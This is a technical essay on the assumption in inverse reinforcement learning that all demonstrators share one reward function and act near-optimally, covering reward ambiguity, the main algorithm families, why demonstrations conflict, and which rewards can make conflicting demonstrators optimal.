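# The consistency assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, and what happens when demonstrations conflict

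## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about its demonstrations

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of machine-learning methods, as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, higher for better ones, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. IRL does the reverse, which helps when people can do a task well but can't write down what doing it well consists of. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving, which they could do competently even though they did not believe they could say with confidence how a driver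 should trade off following distance, lane choice, speed and distance from pedestrians.

A lecture from McGill University (2024) traces inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of inverse optimal control and solved it for systems with a single input. The version used in machine learning began with Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). IRL learns from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The demonstrators are the people or programs whose behaviour was recorded. Most IRL algorithms make the consistency assumption, which is that all the demonstrators pursue the same reward function and pursue it well. Few papers justify this assumption, because it is usually implicit in the notation.

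### What a policy collects

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP is a tuple (S, A, T, γ, D, R), where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, T is the transition probabilities, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, D is a distribution over starting states, and R is a reward function. An IRL learner has everything except R.

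Take a cyclist who rides from home to the office. She can go by a busy street, which takes one step, or along a canal, which takes two. Once at the office she stays there. Let γ be 0.9, and let a policy π give the probability π(a|s) of action a in state s. The discounted return of π is the reward it collects on average, with the reward at step t shrunk by γᵗ:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]

If the reward is 1 for every step at the office and 0 everywhere else, the street route has a return of 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The canal route gets her there one step later, so its return is 7.29.

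The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with the same discounting:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π)

The occupancy measure of the street route is 1 at home, 0.9 on the street and 8.1 at the office. For the canal route, it is 1 at home, 1.71 on the canal and 7.29 at the office. Both add up to 10 because every policy's occupancy measure sums to 1/(1 − γ), and γ is 0.9 here. A policy's return is the sum, over all states, of its occupancy measure times the reward.

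Most of the older algorithms describe each state by a short list of features φ(s) and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s). What matters about a policy is then its feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ], so that V(π) = w · μ(π)

With three features (on the street, on the canal, at the office), the street route has μ = (0.9, 0, 8.1) and the canal route has μ = (0, 1.71, 7.29). A rider with weights (0, 0, 1) takes the street. A rider who hates traffic and has weights (−2, 0, 1) gets 6.3 from the street and 7.29 from the canal, so she takes the canal.

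### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose an observer sees the second rider take the canal every morning and wants to infer her reward weights. Even if the observer knows that the office is worth 1 and the canal 0, any street weight below −0.9 makes the canal the better route, so her behaviour only narrows the street weight to a range. Ng and Russell call this ambiguity degeneracy, and they begin by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, now usually called the feasible reward set.

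Some members of that set are useless. Under a reward of zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so zero fits any behaviour. The same is true of any constant reward c, which gives each of the cyclist's policies a return of exactly 10c. Other members differ from the true reward but rank policies the same way. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, for example, only changes the unit. Potential shaping also preserves the ranking. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function over states. Over a whole trajectory the discounted additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can influence. If Φ is 5 on the street and 0 elsewhere, the cyclist gains 4.5 on turning into the street and loses 5 on leaving it one step later, which is also 4.5 after discounting.

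Some bonuses don't cancel like this. Slides from the University of Edinburgh give the example of a chess program that gets +1 for a win and small extra rewards for captures (0.1 for a pawn, 0.5 for a queen). Unlike potential-based bonuses, the capture rewards can change which play is optimal.

Ambiguity causes trouble when two rewards lead to the same behavior in the observed setting but different behavior elsewhere. Street weights of −2 and −5 both send the cyclist along the canal, so the first set of mornings cannot distinguish them. If the canal path is lengthened to five steps, its return falls to 5.31. The rider with weight −2 now does better on the street, which returns 6.3, while the rider with weight −5 would get only 3.6 there and stays with the canal.

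Ng and Russell addressed this ambiguity with a heuristic that prefers, among the feasible rewards, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. A linear program can find such a reward efficiently. Another approach is to collect more varied data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They show that, for agents whose objective also includes a bonus for randomness, demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. But their result requires demonstrations "for the same reward". Varied data narrow the feasible set only if one reward produced all of them, so this approach also depends on the consistency assumption.

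### Two claims in one assumption

*Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Koev, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is one of the few works to state explicitly the assumption that all demonstrations follow the same underlying reward function and a near-optimal policy, without contradictions. Koev says most IRL algorithms make this assumption. How and Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar observation about the algorithms of their day, which looked for a single reward function to explain the data.

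Koev's sentence contains two claims, and it pays to separate them. One is that the demonstrators share a reward function R*. The other is that each demonstrator i acts nearly optimally for it, meaning that the policy πᵢ falls short of the best achievable return by no more than some small ε:

V(π*) − V(πᵢ) ≤ ε for every i, with both returns measured under R*

The assumptions that demonstrators share a reward and that they act optimally for it can fail independently. Two skilled cyclists with weights (0, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 1) both act optimally but have different rewards. A newcomer who wants only to reach the office quickly, but takes the canal because she misread the map, has the same reward as the first cyclist and acts suboptimally for it. An observer who sees only the routes can't distinguish her from the second cyclist, who takes the canal to avoid traffic.

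The assumption that demonstrators share a reward function has content only if it refers to the reward they really had, or at least to one with enough structure to distinguish good behaviour from bad. The weaker claim that some reward function makes every demonstrator near-optimal is always true, because the zero reward makes all behaviour optimal.

Researchers relaxed the near-optimality half early, since people make mistakes. The usual device is Boltzmann rationality. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses actions with probability

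P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better one. For the cyclist who cares only about the office, the two routes are worth 8.1 and 7.29. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, at β = 1 she takes the street 69% of the time, and at β = 5 she takes it 98% of the time. The model allows for slips, and it makes big mistakes rarer than small ones. It doesn't allow for other aims. Under her reward the canal is never the likelier choice at any positive β, so a rider who takes it every day for a year is a very poor fit to the model however much noise the analyst allows.

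### Where the assumption enters each family of algorithm

**Optimality constraints.** Ng and Russell's first algorithms start from a complete policy. In course slides, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the short proof of their condition: the reward in the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the policy is optimal exactly when its action leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Writing P_π for the transition matrix under the policy's own actions, P_a for the matrix under some other action a, and I for the identity matrix, the condition is

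(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every a

The shared reward is the single vector R, and the "≥ 0" means that the demonstrator's policy is assumed to be optimal under R. A second demonstrator with a different policy would add more inequalities on the same R.

Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method averages the discounted feature totals of all m demonstrations into one vector, μ̂_E, which assumes that the demonstrations share one reward. The algorithm then finds the weight vector w under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for that w, and repeats. The method assumes little about how close to optimal the demonstrations are. The expert must be trying to maximise the reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and Abbeel and Ng guarantee only a policy that does about as well as the expert.

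*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) applies the Boltzmann idea to whole paths. The probability of a path ζ is proportional to exp(θ · f_ζ), where f_ζ counts the features along the path and θ holds the reward weights. The method chooses the single θ that makes all the demonstrations together most probable. The gradient of that objective is the average feature count in the demonstrations minus the average under the model, so here too the demonstrations affect θ only through their average across all demonstrators.

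**Bayesian IRL.** *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) draws one reward function R from a prior distribution and multiplies together the Boltzmann probabilities of every observed action given that R. (The paper writes α where this report writes β.) The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, which expresses uncertainty about a single reward function rather than allowing for several at once. The paper lists the use of evidence from multiple experts among the method's advantages, but because the model has only one R, this holds if and only if the experts share it.

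Fu, Luo and Levine introduced adversarial IRL in 2017. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) counts it among the sample-based descendants of the maximum entropy approach. The method trains a policy against a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the demonstrators' steps from the policy's, and the learned reward is a component of that classifier. It uses a single discriminator and gives every demonstration the same label, "expert".

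The Bayesian and maximum entropy models are similar but not identical. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. If the demonstrator chooses between whole paths, each route has a probability of one third, but if the demonstrator chooses action by action, the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each. So when two families of models give different results for the same demonstrations, part of the difference may come from the noise model rather than the demonstrators.

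### Why researchers made it, and what it costs

The best reason to assume a single reward is that it keeps the problem solvable. The optimality constraints are linear in R, and the maximum entropy objective has no local maxima below the global one when the transitions are deterministic, so standard optimisers handle both. If each demonstrator can have either of two unknown rewards, the learner must also decide which reward each demonstrator has. For 25 demonstrators there are about 34 million possible assignments, even assuming that two is the right number of rewards. If every demonstration has its own reward, none of them carries any information about the others.

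Pooling also gives a researcher more data. Abbeel and Ng prove that m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert's return with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of features. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 5% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, that is about 77,000 demonstrations. The bound is very cautious (in their grid-world tests, a handful of demonstrations was enough to come close to the expert), but it shows why a researcher with many drivers and few trips from each would want to pool the trips.

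Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. They pooled the demonstrations, regardless of who made them, and learned a single reward function from 22 road and turn features, which they call the drivers' "collective utility function." On trips they had held back, its predicted route shared 78.8% of the distance with the real one, against 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route. This is decent evidence that a pooled reward can be useful for prediction, but weak evidence that the drivers shared a reward, because the other models in the comparison did not fit drivers individually either.

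Other early experiments used only one demonstrator at a time, so the question hardly arose. For their driving simulator, either Abbeel or Ng drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm learned each style separately, and the weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one. There was no reason to average the two drives, but the same person produced both, so knowing who made a demonstration is not always enough to identify the reward behind it.

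This matters most when IRL is used for the more ambitious purpose of learning what people value by watching what they do. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents the method this way, because many tasks we would like to give machines are partly subjective and require the machine to learn about people as well as the world. A car maker that learns from its customers' driving has thousands of demonstrators who were never asked to agree on a style. If a designer gives a machine the resulting reward as its goal, any disagreement among those drivers has already affected the reward's weights, and the weights alone don't show whether there was any. Even a single demonstrator may be inconsistent, which lecture slides by Martin list among the practical problems of IRL.

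## How demonstrators come to contradict each other

Suppose a robot has to get past an obstacle, and two people show it how by remote control. Demonstrator A always goes left and demonstrator B always goes right. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example, a racing driver who sometimes steers left of an obstacle and sometimes right, to show how a learner can fail. A program that copies steering angles directly, and can only produce one angle plus a fixed amount of noise, learns an angle between the two and drives into the obstacle.

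One pair of reward functions that would explain A and B is this:

| Demonstrator | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −10 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −10 | 1 |

Neither demonstrator wants to crash, and each would sacrifice up to 2 units of reward to keep to its preferred side. But the demonstrations contain only the routes, and B could have different reasons for going right.

### Why B might go right

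The simplest reason demonstrators contradict each other is that they have different goals. B may have a parcel to deliver on the right-hand side of the room. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, analyse the movements of mice in a labyrinth with 127 nodes, some of which were short of water. Thirst gave only those mice a reason to head for the water, so pooling the two groups' data gives a learner mixed-reward demonstrations, meaning demonstrations that come from two or more reward functions.

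B may also want exactly what A wants but be used to going round on the right. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of difference among people who steer a robot arm remotely. To pick up a nut and put it on a peg, one operator moved across the table and then down, while another moved down and then across. Gandhi and colleagues regard such choices as subconscious. They trained a policy to copy one operator, then retrained it with ten demonstrations added. The success rate rose from 13.3% to 26.7% when the ten came from the same operator, but fell to 7.3% when they came from the least compatible operator. These are averages of three training runs that varied a good deal, and the operators may have differed in skill as well as style, so style may not explain the whole gap.

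A single demonstrator can also give conflicting demonstrations. Either Abbeel or Ng supplied all five driving styles for their simulator. Those changes were deliberate, but goals also change without anyone planning it. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an animal's goals shift with fatigue, satiation and curiosity. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) uses data from ten water-restricted mice that spent seven hours in the same labyrinth in the dark. A mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, so after a drink it had no immediate reason to stay. The model divides the behaviour into three intentions (seeking water, going home and exploring). The number is partly the researchers' choice, since the task has explicit events only for the first two, and they interpret the third as exploration. Human goals can change much more slowly. *Handling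 Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2020) studies the historical operation of Lake Como, in Italy, where the operator's intentions changed over decades in response to outside forces.

Demonstrators can also contradict each other because one of them lacks the skill to do what they intend. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used demonstrations from six remote operators, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. On a task of placing a square nut on a rod, a simple copying algorithm succeeded 58.7% of the time after learning from 100 demonstrations by the best pair, and 22.0% after learning from 100 by the worst pair. The same algorithm reached 78.7% with 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, but only 52.7% with 300 from all six.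 Real demonstrators can differ in skill and style at once, and Mandlekar and colleagues think the lower score probably came from a mixture of poor demonstrations and different solutions. There may also be no good demonstrator in the group, which is the case that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses.

Demonstrators may also conflict because they have different information. Perhaps B has seen a cable on the left that the robot's sensors missed. If the recording leaves out the cable, an observer will mistake her caution for a preference. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about missing observations of this sort. A demonstrator's beliefs can also change. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting For Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences*, point out that people new to a task or an environment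 change their demonstrations as they learn more about it. B's first ten passes could then contradict her next ten even though she wanted the same thing throughout.

B may also face a constraint that A doesn't. If B's vehicle is too wide for the left-hand gap, she has only one safe route, and she behaves as if she had an enormous dislike of the left. The difference matters when the robot that learns from her is narrow enough to use the left-hand gap safely. A learning algorithm that models the constraint as a dislike will send the robot round the right even when that route is much longer. Equipment can have a milder effect of the same kind, and Mandlekar and colleagues list the control device among the things that shape what human operators do.

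Finally, a demonstrator may want the robot to fail. Koev models malice by negating the intended reward, R_mal = −R. If the intended reward is A's, the malicious demonstrator gets −1 for the left, 10 for the middle and 1 for the right, so it drives into the obstacle. Negating B's reward leads to the same crash. This sabotage is crude, since a cleverer saboteur would drive properly most of the time and crash only where it did the most damage. Koev mentions subtler attacks on the reward signal but leaves them out because they are complex.

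In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) use "mixed demonstrations" to mean a set in which some examples show what to do and others show what to avoid. Their algorithm receives the labels, so it can learn from a crash marked as a crash. Unlike these negative demonstrations, a malicious one causes trouble because it has the same label as the good ones.

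Crashes help narrow down why demonstrations conflict. A and B both lose 10 by crashing, so a difference in their goals or styles would never cause a crash. Any crashes in the data are more likely to come from poor skill, missing information or malice. When every pass is safe and half go each way, the cause is much harder to infer from the routes alone.

### What counts as a conflict

Koev counts two trajectories as conflicting when the agents that made them learned from different reward functions:

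R₁(s, a, s′) ≠ R₂(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the state that follows. This is easy to apply if the experimenter wrote both rewards. But it is too broad, because it also counts rewards that differ only by scaling or potential shaping, such as A's row with every number doubled. Koev ran into this problem himself. He considered using CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole, but agents that had learned from different rewards kept performing the same actions. Under his definition those demonstrations conflict. He dropped the environment because he had difficulty getting conflicting demonstrations out of it, which suggests that he had something narrower in mind.

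As Koev admits, the definition also doesn't measure how much demonstrators conflict. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, by Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, studies teachers whose rewards are random perturbations of one underlying reward. Any two of those teachers almost certainly have different rewards, so they conflict by Koev's test however small the perturbations are, and the test doesn't distinguish their conflict from the one between A and B.

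As an alternative, Koev considered comparing actions state by state and counting how often they differ. This doesn't require knowing the rewards, and scaling or shaping them doesn't affect the result. In a continuous environment, though, two spacecraft almost never have exactly the same position and speed, so there are almost no matching states to compare. One could treat nearby states as the same, but one would have to choose a distance threshold for each environment, and a small change in position can require a large change in action.

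Counting actions also gives the wrong answer in two situations. It overstates disagreement when people are indifferent between actions. Two people who don't care which side they take may happen to choose different sides, and the count will show complete disagreement although neither would have minded the other side. It understates disagreement when people with different goals share most of a route. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) gives the example of a driver with three possible destinations, whose trips all use the same road up to the first exit. It calls a state and action that occur under more than one intention a "shared pair", and uses "separability" for how distinct the intentions are in the space of states and actions. If two trips share 90 of their 100 steps, a state-by-state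 count gives 10% disagreement, even though the drivers want to end up in different places.

Gandhi and colleagues offer a workable version of the action-based approach for continuous spaces. They start from a policy π_base that has learned from one operator and score each new state and action for compatibility:

M = 1 − min( (π_base(s) − a)² / λ, 1 ) if novelty(s) < η, and M = 1 otherwise

The researchers measure novelty by training five copies of the policy and checking how much the copies disagree about what to do in state s. If the copies disagree a lot, the state is unfamiliar, and any action is acceptable because more data would help. If they agree, the new action has to be close to theirs. The researchers set the thresholds λ and η using a handful of demonstrations they already know to be incompatible. In the obstacle example, let −1 mean steering left, let 1 mean steering right, and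 let λ be 1. A policy trained on A's demonstrations predicts −1 and B chooses 1, so the squared difference is 4 and M is 0.

This measures how well a demonstration fits an existing policy, not whether two people want different things. If B had gone first, A would be the incompatible one. A demonstration that is different but equally good also scores 0. Gandhi and colleagues intend this, because they want to keep such demonstrations out of a small training set. They report that performance after filtering is at least as good as that of the original policy, but their own results don't fully support this. On a task that involved putting a hammer in a drawer, the original policy succeeded 24.7% of the time, while the success rates after filtering were still only 12.0% and 4.0% for two of the four operators.

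A definition based on rankings avoids the problems with scaling and ties. Let V₁ and V₂ be the returns under the two demonstrators' own rewards, and let π₁ and π₂ be the policies they demonstrated. The demonstrations conflict if

V₁(π₁) > V₁(π₂) and V₂(π₂) > V₂(π₁)

In words, each of them would do worse, by their own lights, if they behaved like the other. The three definitions give different answers for some simple pairs:

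| Pair of demonstrators | Different rewards? | Different actions? | Opposite rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |
| A and someone with all of A's rewards doubled | yes | no | no |
| Two people who don't mind which side, one going each way | no | yes | no |

The ranking definition also gives a rough measure of the degree of conflict. A loses 1 − (−1) = 2 by going right, out of a range of 11 between her best route and her worst. This measure can't show whether A's loss is bigger than B's, because the unit of each person's rewards is arbitrary. The ranking definition also shares a practical drawback with Koev's, because both require the reward functions. An experimenter who wrote them can check for conflict directly, but someone with recordings of people has to infer the rewards first, which is the problem IRL was supposed to solve.

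### Insisting on a side and not caring about it

A third demonstrator, C, gets 0 on either side and −10 in the middle, and tosses a coin each time to choose a side. A hundred passes by C will contain about 50 on the left and 50 on the right. If A and B make 50 passes each and nobody records who made which, the result is also 50 on the left and 50 on the right. Collecting a thousand more unlabelled passes wouldn't help distinguish C from the mix of A and B, because both produce the same proportions.

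The learner should respond differently in the two cases. Ke and colleagues argue that when an expert has no clear preference between several good solutions, a learner only needs to imitate one of them. This is good advice for C, because a robot that always goes left will suit C perfectly. But the same robot would give A everything she wants while B loses 2 units on every pass.

Knowing who made each pass helps only up to a point. If one person made ten passes, all on the same side, she probably wasn't choosing at random, since ten tosses of a fair coin all land the same way only once in 512 attempts. But she could still be indifferent, like C, and go left every time out of habit, because that policy is just as good under C's reward as any other. So ten passes on the left show that her behaviour is regular, but not that she would mind going right.

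Changing the situation can show whether the unlabelled passes come from A and B or from C. Suppose a puddle on the right lowers everyone's reward for going that way by 1. C now prefers the left, whatever her habits were, because her reward is 0 on the left and −1 on the right. B still goes right, because her reward is now 0 there and −1 on the left. Assuming everyone acts optimally, the passes should still split evenly if they come from A and B, but should all go left if they come from C. The test only detects preferences stronger than the puddle's penalty. If B preferred the right by only 0.5, she would switch to the left too, and the test could not distinguish her from C.

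### How researchers simulate conflict

It is hard to arrange a known amount of conflict between human demonstrators, so most experiments use artificial agents. The researcher takes a simulated environment with a reward function, writes one or more altered versions of the reward, and trains an agent on each version by ordinary reinforcement learning. Once the agents perform well, the researcher records their trajectories, mixes them in chosen proportions, and gives them to the learning algorithm without labeling which agent produced each one.

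Koev did this in three environments and chose synthetic demonstrations partly because human ones are expensive to collect. In Lunar Lander, a small spacecraft has to land on a pad in the middle of the screen. He added a term to the standard reward r so that one agent would approach from the left and another from the right:

left: r − 10(x − 0.5)  right: r + 10(x − 0.5)

where x is the horizontal position, with 0 at the pad. He then mixed their demonstrations in proportions from 50:50 to 10:90. The two rewards look like mirror images, but they aren't quite. Directly above the pad, the first adds 5 units at every time step and the second takes 5 away. The left-hand agent therefore has a reason to stay in the air and the right-hand agent has a reason to land quickly, so the two may disagree about speed as well as direction.

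His second environment is the same game with a penalty of 1 unit for firing an engine. One agent learned to use the main engine sparingly, and the other learned to use the side engines sparingly. Their behaviour still overlapped, because a spacecraft can't slow down enough to land with the side engines alone. The third environment is a small grid with a gold piece, a gem, a home square and two dragons. One agent was rewarded only for the gold and the other only for the gem. Koev chose this grid because the objects' positions keep the two routes mostly apart. To create malicious agents, he negated the reward in each environment. In the grid, the resulting agent walks to a dragon's square and keeps pushing against the edge of the map until the dragon kills it. Koev treats the three environments as increasing degrees of conflict, and found that learning got harder from the first to the third.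 But the environments also differ in many other ways, and he has no common scale for measuring conflict.

Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built opposition into a single environment instead. They used a grid of 32 by 32 squares, with coloured objects scattered over it, and sorted the squares into three types according to how near they are to particular colours. A reward function gives +5 to one type, −10 to another and 0 to the third, which allows six different reward functions. In the main comparison they used three of them:

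| Reward function | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +5 | −10 | 0 |
| Second | −10 | 0 | +5 |
| Third | 0 | +5 | −10 |

Each type of square earns the most reward under one reward function and the least under another. The demonstrations come from the optimal policy for each reward function, with the same number from each. This makes the conflict severe and evenly balanced, which helps test whether an algorithm can separate the three groups, but there is no particular reason to expect this kind of conflict among people.

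Both of these designs use a single reward throughout each demonstration. Zhu and colleagues simulated a change of goal partway through a demonstration. Their agent sets out across a 5 by 5 grid towards a destination. Each time it runs into a barrier, it has a 30% chance of switching policy, either giving up and heading back to the start or, if it had already given up, trying again.

### How people differ from simulated demonstrators

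In these simulations, the researcher knows which agent has which reward function. The agents usually act well according to their own rewards, so only their goals vary. Mandlekar and colleagues' six operators differed in both skill and choice of solution, and nobody had written down a reward function for any of them.

The trained agents choose each action from the current state alone, whereas a human operator's next action can also depend on past actions and the history of the attempt, as Mandlekar and colleagues note. They compared a simple copying algorithm with one that has a memory of earlier steps, on a task in which a robot arm moves a drink can between bins. Memory raised the success rate from 86.0% to 100% with demonstrations from the six operators, but only from 64.7% to 68.7% with demonstrations from trained agents. Memory may help more with human demonstrations partly because the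 start of a movement reveals which style the operator is using.

The same comparison included BCQ, a reinforcement learning algorithm that works from a fixed set of recordings. With the agents' demonstrations it scored 75.3%, against 64.7% for simple copying, but with the six people's demonstrations it scored 62.7%, against 86.0%. None of these algorithms is an IRL method, and the agents differed in skill rather than goals, so this isn't direct evidence about IRL with conflicting demonstrations. Still, the better algorithm for simulated demonstrators can be the worse one for people, which is a good reason for caution about results that come only from simulations.

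People can also change how they demonstrate when asked. Gandhi and colleagues showed operators five example runs in the original style, then gave them a green or red signal during their own attempts. If more than 5% of the steps in an attempt were completely incompatible, the system rejected it and showed the operator where it had gone wrong. Demonstrations collected this way improved success rates by up to 25%, whereas demonstrations collected without guidance could lower them by 20%. If B goes right out of habit, asking her to go left may remove the contradiction. If she has a parcel to deliver on the right, she may still comply, and her recordings will then agree with A's even though her goal hasn't changed.

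## Which rewards can make every demonstrator optimal

Even if A always goes left round the obstacle and B always goes right, some reward functions make both of them optimal. Finding those functions takes only linear inequalities, because a policy's return is its occupancy measure multiplied by the reward. Let d be a policy's occupancy measure, rescaled by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to 1. A demonstrator with occupancy measure d_e is optimal under a reward r if

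r · d_e ≥ r · d for every occupancy measure d that some policy can achieve

Each of these inequalities is linear in r, so the feasible reward set is a region with flat sides. Listing every policy would take too long, but there is a shorter test. Look for a number v(s) for each state such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Numbers that satisfy this are at least as high as the best return available from each state. If their average over the starting states, times 1 − γ, equals r · d_e, then no policy can beat the demonstrator. The test needs one inequality for each state and action plus one equation, which a linear program can handle.

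Each demonstrator has their own feasible reward set. A reward makes every demonstrator optimal if it belongs to all of these sets.

### Why the surviving rewards are ties

For exactly optimal demonstrators, pooling the data first gives the same answer as checking the demonstrators one by one. Write J(r) for the best achievable return under r, and call J(r) − r · d the gap of d. A gap is never negative. Let the pooled occupancy measure be d̄ = λ₁d₁ + … + λ_K d_K, where λ_k is the share of the data that comes from demonstrator k. The shares are positive and add up to 1, so

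J(r) − r · d̄ = Σ λ_k ( J(r) − r · d_k )

For any reward, the pooled occupancy measure's shortfall from the optimal return is a weighted average of the individual demonstrators' shortfalls. No shortfall can be negative, so a reward makes the pooled occupancy measure optimal only if it makes every contributing demonstrator optimal. The proof requires all demonstrators to act in the same environment with the same starting distribution. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues use the same identity in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026).

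Every reward that makes all the demonstrators optimal therefore gives them the same maximal return, J(r). The proportion of demonstrators who choose each behaviour does not affect which rewards qualify, so ninety-nine people who go left and one who goes right leave the same rewards as one of each. A constant reward always qualifies, so the set is never empty, and a learner that checks only whether some reward fits cannot detect disagreement among its demonstrators.

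If we treat the obstacle as a single choice between left and right, the occupancy measure is just the proportion of passes on each route. A is optimal only if r(left) ≥ r(right), and B is optimal only if r(right) ≥ r(left), so both are optimal only if the two rewards are equal. This rules out both A's and B's real rewards, and a robot that learns equal rewards has no basis for choosing a route.

With a middle route, the condition becomes r(left) = r(right) ≥ r(middle). Every reward that meets it, except the constant one, ranks both sides above the middle, so a robot trained on any of these rewards will avoid the obstacle. This matters because crashing is far worse for A and B than passing on the wrong side. But these rewards describe someone like C, not A or B, so the robot may still always take the side that either A or B dislikes.

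If even one demonstrator drives into the obstacle, the middle has to be at least as good as either side. Then only constant rewards make every demonstrator optimal, however many other people went round.

In longer tasks, a tie can depend on the details of the environment. The two cyclists have weights (0, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 1) for the street, the canal and the office, so the first takes the street and the second takes the canal. If an observer knows that the canal is worth 0 and the office 1, the only street weight that makes both riders optimal is −0.9, which makes each route worth 7.29 but is neither rider's actual weight. If the canal path grows from two steps to three, its return falls to 6.56, and with a street weight of −0.9, everyone should take the street. The second rider would still choose the canal, because the street is worth only 6.3 to her.

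### Allowing for imperfect demonstrators

People are rarely exactly optimal, so Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator k an allowance ε_k, which is an upper bound on her gap under the true reward. Their joint feasible set is the intersection of the individual sets:

R(D) = R(d₁; ε₁) ∩ … ∩ R(d_K; ε_K), where R(d_k; ε_k) = { r : J(r) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k }

The linear test still works, with an inequality for each demonstrator in place of the equation. Requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions fixes their scale.

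If A and B may each fall short of optimal by up to ε and there is no middle route, the remaining rewards satisfy |r(left) − r(right)| ≤ ε, a band around indifference. With this allowance, the set of accepted rewards depends on whether the learner tracks who made each demonstration. A half-and-half pool falls short of optimal by only half the difference between the two routes' rewards, so a learner that applied the same ε to the pool would accept differences of up to 2ε.

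The band contains the true reward only if ε is large enough. Suppose A's reward is the true one. Adding 10 to each entry and dividing by 20 gives 0.55 for the left, 0 for the middle and 0.45 for the right, so B falls short of the optimum by 0.1. The band contains this reward if B's allowance is 0.1, but not if it is 0.05.

Even with the scaling rule, if everyone's allowance is positive, any reward, including the saboteur's, fits within the allowances once it is mixed with enough of the constant reward. Mixing A's reward half and half with the constant reward, for example, gives about 0.44, 0.17 and 0.39, which ranks the routes in the same order but leaves the first and third only 0.05 apart. The allowances therefore limit how strongly a reward can favour one demonstrator over another, but not which one it favours.

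The learner's choice of reward from the set therefore matters a lot. Kim and colleagues pick one that maximises the difference between the demonstrators' average return and the return of a much worse baseline policy, such as acting at random. In the three-route obstacle example, with an allowance of 0.1 for every demonstrator, their rule returns exactly A's reward if more demonstrators go left than right, and exactly B's if more go right. If the numbers are equal, A's reward, B's reward and every reward between them score the same, so the result depends on the solver. The number of demonstrators on each side can therefore change which reward the rule picks, even though it had no effect on which rewards were in the set.

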